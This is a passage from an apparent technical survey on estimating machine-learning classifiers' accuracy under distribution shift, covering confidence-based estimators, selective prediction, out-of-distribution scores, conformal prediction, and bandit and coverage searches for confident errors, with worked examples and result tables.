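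where both shares are of all predictions. If the new batch has 180 errors above the cut-off and 100 correct predictions below it, the true accuracy is 67%, which is 8 points lower than the estimate.

Confident errors lower a classifier's accuracy without adding to the predictions below the confidence cut-off. Suppose an image classifier has a source accuracy of 92% and a cut-off of 0.71. A new batch contains 1,000 pictures like the source pictures and 250 white dogs, which the classifier labels "cat" with confidence 0.95. Only 80 of the 1,250 predictions fall below the cut-off, so the estimated accuracy, which is the share of predictions at or above it, rises to 93.6%. The true accuracy falls to 73.6%, because the classifier is right on only 920 pictures.

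Thresholded confidence can work better when such cases were rare in training rather than absent. Garg and colleagues analyse a classifier with one feature that always points to the right label and another that usually does. They prove that the estimate stays accurate when the unreliable feature becomes less reliable in the target domain. The source domain already contains inputs on which the two features conflict, and the classifier gets some of them right and some wrong, so the cut-off accounts for them. When these inputs become more common, errors above the cut-off and correct predictions below it increase by the same proportion. In the black-dog training data, colour and shape never conflict, so the cut-off cannot account for white dogs. They also show that the estimate can become too high if the reliable feature covers a narrower range of values in the target domain than in the source.

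The method also needs adjusting to estimate the confident-error rate. With a cut-off of 0.71, it counts every prediction with confidence above 0.95 as correct, so the estimated error rate above 0.95 is always zero. The user would have to set a new cut-off using only the source predictions above 0.95. Even then, errors that resemble correct predictions would make the estimate too low.

### Why no method works for every shift

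These failures have a common cause. Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine the target accuracy only if they also determine P(y | x) in the target domain. So estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier for the target domain. More unlabelled data doesn't help, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of the source domain and the target inputs.

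They illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, but an invented example is simpler. A classifier labels a review positive if it contains a certain phrase and negative otherwise. The source data consist of 500 positive reviews, 300 of which contain the phrase, and 500 negative ones, 50 of which contain it. The classifier is right on 300 + 450 = 750 of the 1,000. In a new batch of 1,000 reviews, only 200 contain the phrase.

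Under covariate shift, a review with the phrase is as likely to be positive as before. The classifier is still right on 300 out of every 350 reviews with the phrase and 450 out of every 650 without it, so its accuracy on the new batch is about 73%. Under label shift, the batch can have 200 reviews with the phrase only if it has 200 positive reviews, 120 of which contain the phrase, and 800 negative ones, 80 of which do. The classifier is then right on the 120 positive reviews with the phrase and the 720 negative reviews without it, which is 84% of the batch. Accuracy therefore falls under covariate shift and rises under label shift, even though the batch looks the same in both cases.

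Someone who knows the shift is a covariate shift can use importance weighting. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, this method gives labelled source examples more weight if their features are more common in the new batch than in the source data, then measures accuracy on the weighted examples. In the phrase example, each source review with the phrase gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.35, or 0.57, and each of the others gets 0.80 / 0.65, or 1.23, which gives the 73%. Under label shift, the user estimates the new class proportions and weights by class instead.

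The methods depend on different assumptions:

| Method | What has to hold | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting by features | P(y given x) stays the same, and every kind of target input also occurs in the source | A missing subgroup, or new labelling rules |
| Average confidence | The classifier is calibrated on the target data | Any added overconfidence |
| Difference of confidences | Overconfidence stays the same, or accuracy falls with confidence at the rate learned from other shifts | Accuracy that falls while confidence stays high |
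| Thresholded confidence | Errors above the cut-off equal correct predictions below it | Confident errors from a new subgroup |
| Disagreement between two networks | The networks disagree as often as one of them is wrong | Errors that both networks make |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line | Shared errors that become more common |

Two networks trained on black dogs and light-coloured cats will probably both classify a white dog as a cat. If accuracy is estimated from how often the networks agree, this shared mistake raises the estimate.

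Moreo proves that the difficulty of estimating accuracy extends to estimating class proportions and to calibration. With two labels, a perfect method for any one of these tasks would also solve the other two. The argument requires a separate accuracy for each predicted label. For example, if a classifier labels 600 reviews positive with 80% accuracy and 400 negative with 90% accuracy, the batch must contain 520 positive reviews, of which 480 were labeled correctly and 40 were mislabeled as negative.

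### How far off the estimates are

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on text and images, using networks that they had recalibrated on source data. The table shows the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns are for a classifier with 17 broad classes of living things:

| Method | Amazon reviews | Online comments | Known subgroups | New subgroups |
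|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| Difference of confidences | 2.3 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 25.7 |
| Disagreement between two networks | 17.9 | 16.7 | 9.9 | 23.5 |
| Thresholded confidence | 1.6 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 14.5 |

Thresholded confidence did best throughout, but its error more than tripled when the pictures showed subgroups absent from training. The Amazon reviews were probably an easy case, since even average confidence was off by only 2.4 points. Disagreement did badly on both text datasets, possibly because the two networks started from the same pretrained language model and therefore made many of the same mistakes.

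Guillory and colleagues got similar results for images. On natural shifts, average confidence missed the true accuracy by 9.2 points, the plain difference of confidences by 7.2, and the version fitted on other shifts by 5.0. They also ran an extreme test on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that other researchers had chosen because classifiers get them wrong. By design, it contains the most confident errors of the sets they tested. Average confidence was off by 48 points on ImageNet-A, and the fitted difference was off by 39 when fitted on artificial shifts and 29 when fitted on natural ones.

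Both confidence-based estimates would have failed badly on text for the language model Mixtral in Schmaltz's test, where its confidence was almost always at least 0.95. Average confidence would have put its accuracy on the social media posts at 95% or more, when it was about 68%. The plain difference of confidences could have subtracted at most about 5 points from Mixtral's 93% accuracy on film reviews, giving an estimate of at least 88%, which is 20 points too high.

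Newer comparisons have not produced a clear winner. *ALSA* (2025) proposes two estimators that use the raw class scores before softmax. On two newly collected test sets for CIFAR-10, the better of the two was off by 1.2 and 0.6 points, compared with 1.3 and 4.6 for thresholded confidence. But the better estimator was different on each set, and a user without labels can't tell in advance which one to trust. On artificially damaged images, thresholded confidence beat both, with an error of 2.3 points.

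For sentiment, Moreo's 2025 comparison gives indirect evidence from batches of 250 reviews that shift step by step from one review site to another. Moreo turned three accuracy estimators into recalibration methods by estimating accuracy separately within six bands of the classifier's probability. The method based on difference of confidences ranked among the three best of all those tested, but the one based on thresholded confidence did not. Thresholded confidence gives an accuracy of 100% for any band entirely above the cut-off, so it is poorly suited to narrow bands even if it works well for a whole batch. Moreo's result is therefore compatible with those of Garg and colleagues.

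Fitting the estimator separately for each class can help when class proportions change. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) includes a test on heart images in which only the two rarest classes remain. Separate fitting reduced the error from about 10 points to 4 for recalibrated average confidence, and from about 14 to 5 for the difference of confidences. Thresholded confidence was off by about 3 points with or without separate fitting.

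Overestimating accuracy is usually worse for safety than underestimating it, but average errors do not distinguish between the two. *ODD* (2025) therefore also reports how often the predicted accuracy is no higher than the true accuracy. It builds on Dis², which searches for a second classifier that agrees with the original on source data but disagrees with it as much as possible on target data. In the white-dog example, a classifier that relies mainly on shape would meet these criteria, so the search can reveal a risk that two ordinary training runs would probably miss. ODD's estimates are closer to the true accuracy than Dis²'s, but they are too high somewhat more often. Both methods avoid overestimates much more reliably than the earlier methods in the comparison.

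Another option is to use evidence from a different model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing estimators become unreliable under shift because they rely entirely on the model they are evaluating. Its method also consults a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. A foundation model that recognises white dogs would disagree with the colour-based classifier on the pictures that the classifier confidently gets wrong. This helps only where the foundation model is right, and without labels the user has to assume that too.

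## Deciding which single predictions to hold back

People use selective prediction to choose which predictions to hold back, because an accuracy estimate for a batch does not show which ones are wrong. They rank the inputs by a score, accept the classifier's labels for the top share and send the rest to a person. The bookshop in the earlier example did this, using confidence as the score.

Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

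selective risk = wrong answers / answered inputs

In an illustrative case, a classifier labels 1,000 reviews and the shop holds back the 200 with the lowest confidence, so coverage is 80%.

| | Source domain | After a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among all 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Errors among the 200 held back | 80 | 90 |
| Errors among the 800 answered | 20 | 210 |
| Selective risk | 2.5% | 26% |

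In the source domain, holding back the least confident fifth of the reviews lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.5%. After the shift, it lowers the rate only from 30% to 26%. Out of 1,000 shifted reviews with 300 errors, this catches about 92 errors, while holding back 200 reviews at random would catch about 60, so low confidence has become a weak sign of error. A better score could catch more, but even if all 200 held-back reviews were errors, 100 errors would remain among the 800 answers, a selective risk of 12.5%.

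The staff who read the held-back reviews would hardly notice the change. They correct 80 labels before the shift and 90 after it, while the errors in the answered reviews, which they never see, rise from 20 to 210. They would also have to check a random sample of the answered reviews to notice this rise.

Many users hold back every prediction below a fixed confidence cut-off, instead of holding back a fixed share of predictions. If confidence falls on the new data, more reviews drop below the cut-off, which limits the number of errors that get through but gives the staff more to read. This protection fails if confidence stays high. The language model Mixtral had a confidence of at least 0.95 on almost every post in the earlier sentiment test, so a cut-off of 0.95 would have held back almost none of them.

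### How well a score separates right from wrong

A common measure of a score is its AUROC for error detection. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose the score in the example takes only two values, high for the 800 answered reviews and low for the other 200. In the source domain, 87% of the correct predictions have the high value and 80% of the wrong ones have the low value. A random pair of one correct and one wrong prediction is in the right order with probability 0.87 × 0.80, or about 0.69. Another 28% of pairs tie and count as half, which adds 0.14 and gives an AUROC of 0.83. After the shift, the same calculation gives 0.57.

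AUROC does not depend on how many errors there are, so a classifier can have a good AUROC and still be wrong on most of the inputs it answers. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that AUROC can also rise when a scoring method changes the classifier and makes it worse, because the added errors may be easy to detect. They recommend AURC, the average selective risk over all possible cut-offs, where lower is better.

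In one comparison on CIFAR-100, the better method depended on the measure. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. ConfidNet had the better AUROC, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and had the lower average selective risk, 6.7% against 7.3%.

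### Confidence and raw scores

The simplest score is confidence, which papers often call the maximum softmax probability. Rounding can make the most confident predictions tie, which destroys their ranking. With the usual 32-bit numbers, a logit lead of 20 over the other classes and a lead of 30 both give a probability of exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues found rounding errors in 82% of a vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. This change is a good first step for anyone who ranks predictions by confidence, since it needs no new data or training.

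An alternative is to use the highest raw score before softmax. Scores of 12 and 10 give the same confidence as scores of 3 and 1, but the highest raw score still distinguishes the two pairs. The lower pair may come from an input that has few of the features the network associates with either class.

### Distance from the training data

Other scores measure how far an input lies from the training examples, usually in the features that the network computes rather than in pixels or words. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features with the average for each class and allows for how much the features normally vary within a class. If one feature usually varies by 2 units and another by 10, a deviation of 6 is unusual for the first feature and ordinary for the second.

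Bendale and Boult propose OpenMax, which replaces the softmax layer with one that includes an "unknown" class. For each class, OpenMax averages the raw scores of the training pictures that the network classified correctly. It then fits a curve to the largest distances from that average and uses the curve to estimate the probability that a new picture is an outlier. For each of the few highest-scoring classes, it subtracts part of the score according to this probability and adds that part to the score for "unknown".

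Suppose a picture scores 8 for "hammerhead shark", 3 for "whale" and 1 for "baseball". Softmax gives "hammerhead shark" a probability of 0.99. If OpenMax moves 60% of the hammerhead score to "unknown" because the pattern is unusual, the scores become 3.2, 3 and 1, with 4.8 for "unknown". "Hammerhead shark" now has a probability of 0.15 and "unknown" has 0.72, so the system rejects the picture.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network, with 50,000 pictures of known classes, 15,000 of unknown classes and 15,000 artificial images made to fool a network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold did. The gain is modest, and the test set contains far more fooling images than most users will meet. Tuning OpenMax also requires a sample of pictures from unknown classes, which may not resemble those that arrive later.

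Schmaltz combines confidence with two facts about the training data. The similarity q counts how many of the nearest training examples, starting from the closest, have the same predicted label and a correct prediction, and stops at the first that does not. The factor d falls from 1 to 0 as the nearest training example gets farther away. The probability of class i with raw score z_i is then

(2 + q)^(d × z_i) / Σ_c (2 + q)^(d × z_c)

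With two classes and a lead of 3, ordinary softmax gives a confidence of 0.95. The new formula gives 0.89 when q is 0 and d is 1, and 0.80 when q is 98 and d is 0.1. When d is 0, it gives 0.50 however large the lead is. This removes the high confidence that Hein and colleagues proved occurs in ReLU networks far from the data.

The full method adds safety margins and a rule for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Schmaltz set it to accept only predictions with an estimated probability of at least 0.95. It accepted 65% of the film reviews, and 0.4% of those accepted were wrong. It rejected all 4,750 social media posts, which prevented errors but left a person to read every post, even though the classifier had labelled about three quarters of them correctly.

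The result on exam questions is more useful. Schmaltz trained the method on GPT-4o's answers to labelled questions, using seven numbers per answer, including the answer's probability and the model's stated confidence. The method accepted 38% of the answers on MMLU and 22% on the harder MMLU-Pro, and about 4% of the accepted answers were wrong on each benchmark. Accepting every answer with a stated confidence of at least 0.95 gave similar coverage, 35% and 16%, but the error rate was about three times as high on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU.

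### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of classifiers trained separately for the same task. It improves calibration, and the share of its members that agree on a label provides another score. Disagreement can reveal inputs for which the training data don't determine the label, but it misses errors that all members share.

Monte Carlo dropout can substitute for an ensemble and takes less computation to train, because it needs only one network. Jaeger and colleagues used 50 runs per picture, with mixed results. On damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, averaging the runs of a conventional image network lowered the average selective risk (AURC) from 9.3% to 8.1%. For a vision transformer on tissue images from the shifted test set, it rose from 6.3% to 30%. AURC includes the classifier's own errors, so we can't tell from these figures how much of either change came from how the predictions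 were ranked.

On familiar data, the average uncertainty within each run generally worked better than disagreement between runs, as theory predicts. Disagreement had no matching advantage under shift, although in theory it should be most useful on new classes. Treating disagreement as a special detector of unfamiliar inputs is therefore risky, though the test does not cover ensembles of separately trained networks.

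### Unknown classes and unfamiliar members of known classes

A lorry and a white dog are both new to the cat-and-dog classifier, but they call for different treatment. The lorry belongs to neither class, so any label is wrong, whereas the classifier could have labelled the white dog correctly.

Researchers often test out-of-distribution detectors only on inputs like the lorry. Jaeger and colleagues object that these tests measure whether a detector recognises a change in the data, although its stated purpose is usually to find the classifier's errors. A detector scores well for accepting a familiar picture even if the classifier gets it wrong. When the picture is unfamiliar but belongs to a known class, it is often unclear whether the detector should flag it. In their example, a classifier for apes and bears is shown a breed of ape absent from its training data. If it labels the animal "ape",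 the detector has no error to catch.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 pictures, 100 show lorries and 900 show cats or dogs. The classifier mislabels 90 of the cats and dogs. A detector rejects 95 of the lorries and 40 of the animals, including 4 mislabelled ones. Although it has found 95% of the outliers, 91 of the 865 remaining labels (10.5%) are wrong, slightly more than the classifier's 10% error rate on cats and dogs alone.

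Jaeger and colleagues compared the two kinds of shift by testing scores on new classes, new subgroups of known classes and damaged pictures. The table shows the average selective risk for a vision transformer. Figures can be compared only within a row, because the number of errors differs between rows.

| Change of data | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue images, shifted test set | 6.3% | 9.5% |
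| New subgroups of broad object classes | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Damaged CIFAR-100 pictures | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| House numbers, digits absent from training | 14.7% | 12.4% |
| House numbers to animals and vehicles | 5.3% | 4.9% |

Distance did better than confidence on the new classes shown here, but worse where the classes stayed the same. Across the whole study, confidence, with or without dropout, was best or close to best everywhere except on new classes. Three methods that train a network to detect its own errors did not beat confidence across the range of shifts.

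The alternatives to confidence were usually worse, which is a reason to use it as the baseline but not to trust it under shift. Its average selective risk rose from about 0.01% on the unshifted tissue images to 6.3% on the shifted ones, and from 0.2% to 10.5% for the broad object classes.

A user who expects both kinds of input can combine scores. Bendale and Boult reject a picture if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the top probability is low, because an unknown class close to a known one may have a normal pattern of scores but a low overall level. Neither check would reliably catch the white dog. Bendale and Boult also observed that OpenMax often rejects known pictures that the network got wrong, especially those with several objects, such as a lizard and a jeep.

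### A test on financial text

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, tested several scores on a different text task, which was to find the names of people, organisations and places. They trained models on about 1,000 sentences from company filings and tested them on filings, financial news and general tweets. The models included BERT, an encoder that labels each word, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that writes out a list of names.

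For Qwen, the researchers compared the probability of the whole output, the probability of the name alone and the share of five random samples that contained the name. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong names:

| Score | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, label probability | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| Qwen, whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Qwen, name only | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
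| Qwen, agreement of five samples | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

BERT's label probability was the best score on filings but the worst on both news and tweets, so a user who chose a score by its results on source data would have picked the wrong one. Zheng and colleagues compare this failure with a 2020 finding by Kamath, Jia and Liang that softmax confidence became unreliable when question-answering models moved to a new domain.

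The probability of the whole output is probably less useful for identifying errors because most of the output is formatting. Suppose 18 of 20 tokens are brackets and similar symbols, each with a probability of 0.999, and the other two make up the name. If each name token has a probability of 0.9, the geometric mean over all 20 tokens is 0.99. If each has a probability of 0.3, the mean is still 0.89. For a language model used as a sentiment classifier, the same reasoning favours using the probability of the label word alone.

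Repeated sampling takes about six times as much computation as a single answer, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. On tweets, Qwen often listed prominent capitalised words as people or organisations in all five samples. The researchers write that "consistency measures stability of a bias, not correctness." On both news and tweets, agreement was least reliable as a guide to accuracy when it was highest, which is when a user would accept names without checking.

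Holding back predictions also helped more in some domains than in others. When Qwen answered only the 40% of filing sentences with the highest scores, the share of sentences with an error fell from 34% to under 2%. On news, the share fell from 59% to between 15% and 25% at low coverage. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and selecting by any of the scores did not isolate a usefully large group of correct ones. Even with the name-only score (AUROC 0.721), 57% of names were wrong at 60% coverage.

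The three sets of text differ in topic, period and annotation as well as style, so the study cannot attribute the losses to any one of them. The ranking was also less clear in a single run with a model three times as large, where all three Qwen scores had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.66 on tweets. The researchers conclude that a system should first test whole batches for a severe shift, and hold back single predictions only in domains where the scores still work.

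### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels for each input instead of a single label. It uses labelled calibration examples to choose a cut-off so that the set contains the true label at a target rate, such as 90%. Papers call this rate "coverage", but "hit rate" avoids confusion with the share of inputs answered, which is also called coverage.

A simple version of conformal prediction gives each calibration example a score of 1 minus the probability of its true label. With 999 examples and a coverage target of 90%, the cut-off is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the prediction set for a new input contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A review with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both labels, while one with 0.97 and 0.03 gets only the more probable label.

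When there are only two labels, a set that contains both amounts to holding back the prediction. The guarantee applies to all sets together, not separately to the single-label sets that a user would act on. If 400 of 1,000 reviews get both labels and 100 of the other 600 get the wrong one, 90% of the sets contain the correct label, but about 17% of the single labels are wrong.

The guarantee also requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the classifier gives true labels low probabilities more often in the target domain, more of them fall outside the sets. Schmaltz tested two conformal methods with a coverage target of 95%. About 2% of their single-label sets were wrong on film reviews, compared with about 21% on social media posts, where more than 60% of posts received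 such sets.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the cut-off using unlabelled inputs from the target domain. The method converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar questions close together. A domain classifier then estimates how typical each calibration question is of the target domain, and more typical questions get more weight.

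Suppose half of the calibration questions resemble the target domain, and 20% of these have scores above 0.7, while none of the others do. Without weights, 10% of all scores are above 0.7, so 0.7 is the right cut-off for a 90% target. If the similar half gets 90% of the weight, 18% of the weighted scores are above 0.7, and the cut-off must rise, which makes the sets larger. The method also gives some weight to an infinitely high score, which enlarges the sets further when only a few calibration questions are relevant.

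The researchers calibrated 16 language models on one MMLU subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The target hit rate was 90%. The standard method fell well below it on some pairs for every model, and for several models it missed the target at least slightly on more than half of the pairs. The adjusted method raised the median hit rate for every model, with modestly larger sets, but still missed the target on some pairs.

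Its theory does not guarantee 90% under every shift. The possible shortfall grows with the distance between the new question and the weighted calibration questions, and with how quickly the distribution of scores changes over that distance. The proof assumes that questions with the same embedding have the same distribution of scores in both domains. Reviews that use the word "lightweight" can violate that assumption if the embedding does not distinguish films from laptops. Giving the laptop reviews more weight would then not improve the cut-off for the film reviews.

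## Spending a labelling budget to find confident errors

Withholding low-confidence predictions does not remove confident errors, and finding them requires true labels. The searcher starts with a pool of inputs that the classifier has confidently assigned to the critical class, and an oracle that can provide true labels for only some of them. The searcher chooses inputs one at a time, seeing each true label before choosing the next. Lakkaraju and colleagues set up the problem this way and assume that the searcher sees only the classifier's predicted labels and confidences. A hospital or court that buys a finished model often has no access to its training data or inner workings either.

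In an illustrative pool, a classifier has labelled 1,000 reviews positive with confidence above 0.65, and there is money to label 100 of them:

| Reviews | Number | Confidence | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly confident | 500 | 0.70 | 150 |
| Very confident, ordinary | 400 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Very confident, praising the binding | 100 | 0.95 | 60 |

### Two baselines

Random sampling finds about 23 errors per 100 labels in this pool, because 23% of the predictions are wrong. It needs no assumption about where the errors are, and it is the only method here that directly estimates the pool's error rate.

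Uncertainty sampling labels the least confident predictions above the threshold first and finds about 30 errors. It is a hard baseline to beat when the threshold is as low as 0.65, because errors are common just above that level.

Using all 100 labels on reviews that praise the binding would find 60 errors, but the searcher doesn't know at the start that this group exists. Even if it took 30 random labels to notice the group, those would find about 7 errors and the other 70 labels would find about 42 within the group, for a total of 49.

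The advantage depends on the errors being concentrated. If the 80 errors among the very confident reviews were spread evenly over all 500, labelling 100 of those reviews would find only 16. Uncertainty sampling would find almost twice as many.

### Sorting the pool into groups

Lakkaraju and colleagues first divide the pool into groups of examples with similar features and confidence, hoping that most of the errors will fall into a few groups.

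A standard algorithm lists patterns that occur often in the pool, such as "contains 'binding' and does not contain 'plot'". Each pattern defines a possible group and gets a weight, where lower is better:

weight = λ₁ × feature distance within the group − λ₂ × feature distance to other groups + λ₃ × confidence distance within the group − λ₄ × confidence distance to other groups + λ₅ × number of conditions in the pattern

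The λs set the importance of each part. The last part favours short patterns, which people can read easily.

The algorithm aims to cover every input in the pool with patterns whose total weight is as low as possible. Finding the best set of patterns takes too much computation for large pools, so the algorithm repeatedly picks the pattern that covers the most new inputs per unit of weight. For example, it prefers a pattern that covers 30 new inputs at a weight of 10 to one that covers 40 at a weight of 20. An input that fits several chosen patterns goes to the group with the nearest centre.

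This shortcut gives a total weight of at most ln N times the minimum, where N is the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs the factor is 6.9, which is a loose guarantee, so experiments are needed to test whether the groups are useful.

To check this, the researchers calculated the entropy of the errors across groups:

entropy = −Σ_p s_p × log₂(s_p)

Here s_p is the share of all errors that are in group p. If 40 errors are spread evenly over four groups, the entropy is 2. If one group has 28 errors and the other three have 4 each, the entropy is 1.36, or 32% lower.

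A group may contain many errors simply because it is large. To account for this, the researchers randomly shuffled the inputs among groups of the same sizes. Entropy was 32–37% lower with the real groups than with the shuffled ones on all four datasets. It was also lower than with k-means, a common clustering method, whether k-means used features, confidence or both.

The errors were therefore concentrated in some groups. The Amazon reviews are the best evidence, because nobody had deleted training data to create the shift.

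### Choosing a group for each label

The second step treats choosing which group to label from as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better. Here each group is a machine, and playing it means labelling a random input from the group.

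Each label has a utility:

utility = (1 if the prediction is wrong, otherwise 0) − γ × cost of the label

The researchers set γ to 0.2. Every picture cost 1, so a wrong prediction was worth 0.8 and a correct one −0.2. The cost of a text rose with its length, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, which tilted the search slightly toward short texts.

The algorithm, called UUB, first labels one input from every group. After that it chooses the group with the highest value of

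average utility + √(2 × ln(total count) / group's count)

The second term is a bonus for groups with few labels so far, about which the searcher knows little.

Both terms give older results less weight, because each label removes an input from the group and can change the share of errors among those that remain. The discount is

discount = inputs left in the group now / inputs left when the earlier result came in

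Suppose a group began with 20 inputs, and the oracle had labelled 5 of them at some earlier point and 10 by now. There were 15 unlabelled inputs then and there are 10 now, so the earlier result gets a weight of 10/15, or 0.67. The paper's sentence introducing this formula inverts the ratio. That would give 15/10 and make old results count for more than new ones, so the formula must be the intended version.

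The counts in the bonus are sums of these weights, so the ten results from the group of 20 count as 7.2 instead of 10. Suppose that group's average utility is 0.60, leaving out label costs, and the only other group has 200 inputs, two of them labelled, with no errors found. Adding the bonus to the average utility gives the small group a score of 0.60 + 0.79 = 1.39 and the large group 0 + 1.49 = 1.49, so the next label goes to the large group. If that prediction is correct too, the small group's score becomes 1.40 and the large group's 1.25, and the search returns to the small group.

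### What the bandit found

The researchers set the budget at 20% of the pool and averaged the results over 100 runs. They measured cumulative regret, which is the utility an ideal search would have collected minus the utility the tested search collected.

Given the same groups, UUB had the lowest regret of all the bandit algorithms on the pictures, the film-review snippets and the subjectivity sentences. On the Amazon reviews, an existing algorithm called discounted UCB did slightly better. Discounted UCB reduces the weight of old results at a fixed rate the user has to choose, and its performance depended on that rate. UUB has no such setting, which is a practical advantage because testing several rates would use up labels.

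The full method also had lower regret than random sampling, uncertainty sampling and two searches for inputs unlike the training data. Unlike UUB, those two searches had access to the training data.

The groups that UUB chose on the pictures make sense given the classifier's training data, which included white cats but no dogs other than black ones. UUB often chose the groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and seldom the group of white cats. It picked many chihuahuas for labelling early on and stopped only when none were left.

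### Near-duplicates and coverage

UUB values every error equally, so it gains nothing by leaving a group that keeps producing errors. Bansal and Weld object that a developer learns almost nothing new from the hundredth misclassified white chihuahua. They argue that a set of errors should reveal several weak spots and how far each one extends, and that an error in a crowded part of the data should count for more than an isolated one. A bandit search found the near-identical tabbies by a cage that they show for Kaggle13.

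Their alternative is a coverage utility:

U = Σ_x c_x × (similarity of x to the nearest error found)

The sum covers every input x in the pool, and c_x is the classifier's confidence on x. Similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between inputs grows.

Suppose a pool has six chihuahuas and four brown dogs, all with confidence 0.9. Similarity is 0.8 between two animals of the same kind and 0.1 between animals of different kinds. The first chihuahua found adds 0.9 × (1 + 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1) = 4.86. After that, a second chihuahua would add only 0.18, because the first already covers it almost completely, while a brown dog would add 2.70. UUB would assign the same value to the second chihuahua and the brown dog.

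Adding an error to a set never increases this utility by more than adding it to a subset of that set. For utilities with this property, a search that knew where all the errors were and always chose the one that added the most utility would reach at least 63% of the best possible total. In practice the errors are unknown, so Bansal and Weld's search multiplies the utility each input would add by the estimated probability that its label is wrong, and labels the input with the highest product.

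The estimate starts from the classifier's confidence and changes as labels come in:

estimate = (λ × starting estimate + errors found in the group) / (λ + labels used in the group)

With λ = 2 and a starting estimate of 0.20, finding two errors among three labelled inputs raises the estimate for inputs in the same group to (0.4 + 2) / 5 = 0.48.

Bansal and Weld compared the coverage search with the bandit and with the all-knowing search:

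| Dataset | Gain over the bandit | Share of the all-knowing search's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity sentences (Pang04) | 24% | 63% |
| Film-review snippets (Pang05) | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews (McAuley15) | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs (Kaggle13) | 46% | 48% |

They call the all-knowing search a tractable upper bound. It is only a reference point, because a different choice of errors could score higher.

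The gains over the bandit are unsurprising, since the bandit was designed to maximise a different utility, as Bansal and Weld acknowledge. They also formed the groups with a version of k-means that had separated errors less well than pattern-based grouping in the original study. Both searches used these groups, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it does not test the original method as a whole.

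The utility also depends on the similarity measure. Bansal and Weld compared pictures by their raw pixels, so two white dogs against different backgrounds may count as quite dissimilar, while a white dog and a white cat on the same sofa may count as close. A utility based on those distances can reward varied backgrounds.

### A dispute over uncertainty sampling

Bansal and Weld's plots show their search ahead of uncertainty sampling on all four datasets. Maurer and Bennette found the opposite using the data files that Bansal and Weld published. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs from each dataset and allowed each search 100 labels per sample. Uncertainty sampling reached a higher coverage utility than Bansal and Weld's search on all four datasets.

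They attribute this to a flaw in the utility, which multiplies similarity by the confidence of the neighbouring inputs. If the surrounding predictions were made at 0.95, an error made at 0.66 adds almost as much to the score as one made at 0.97. Low-confidence errors are easier to find, and Maurer and Bennette report that uncertainty sampling found more errors in total. A search meant to find confident errors can therefore score well by collecting many low-confidence ones.

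This explains how uncertainty sampling could win, but not why it won in only one of the two studies. Their experiments differ in pool size, image network and the features used to compare inputs. The selection rule Maurer and Bennette print for the coverage search also omits the sum over the whole pool. If their code omitted it too, they tested a weaker search than the one Bansal and Weld proposed.

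A third group, Dong, Zhang and Demartini (2020), tested both methods on Kaggle13 in *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*. They counted the errors each search found instead of measuring coverage. The coverage search found about as many as uncertainty sampling, and both found more than the bandit.

The bandit's original lead over uncertainty sampling has not held up well on the cat-and-dog pictures. Bansal and Weld, like Dong and colleagues, found that it did worse than uncertainty sampling, and Maurer and Bennette found the two level on their own measure. None of these tests repeats the original conditions exactly, but they are a good reason to treat uncertainty sampling as a serious competitor.

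### Searching for overconfidence

Maurer and Bennette want a search to find places where errors are more common than the confidences imply. Their utility comes from the problem of where to build warehouses, in which each new site should bring a reward and also shorten the distance to customers:

W = Σ_q ln(1 / (1 − c_q)) − average distance from each input to the nearest error found

The sum covers the errors found, and c_q is the confidence of each. An error made at 0.65 confidence scores 1.05, and one made at 0.97 scores 3.51. The second part of the formula favours spreading the search out.

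The search estimates which predictions are wrong by fitting a logistic regression to the labels collected so far, using the inputs' features and the classifier's confidence. Until those labels include at least one correct and one wrong prediction, it uses 1 minus the confidence as its estimate. The researchers acknowledge that the search learns rather slowly when the budget is small.

The reward favours confident errors less strongly than it seems to. Leaving distance aside, the expected reward of a label is the chance of an error times the reward for one. For a calibrated classifier, this gives:

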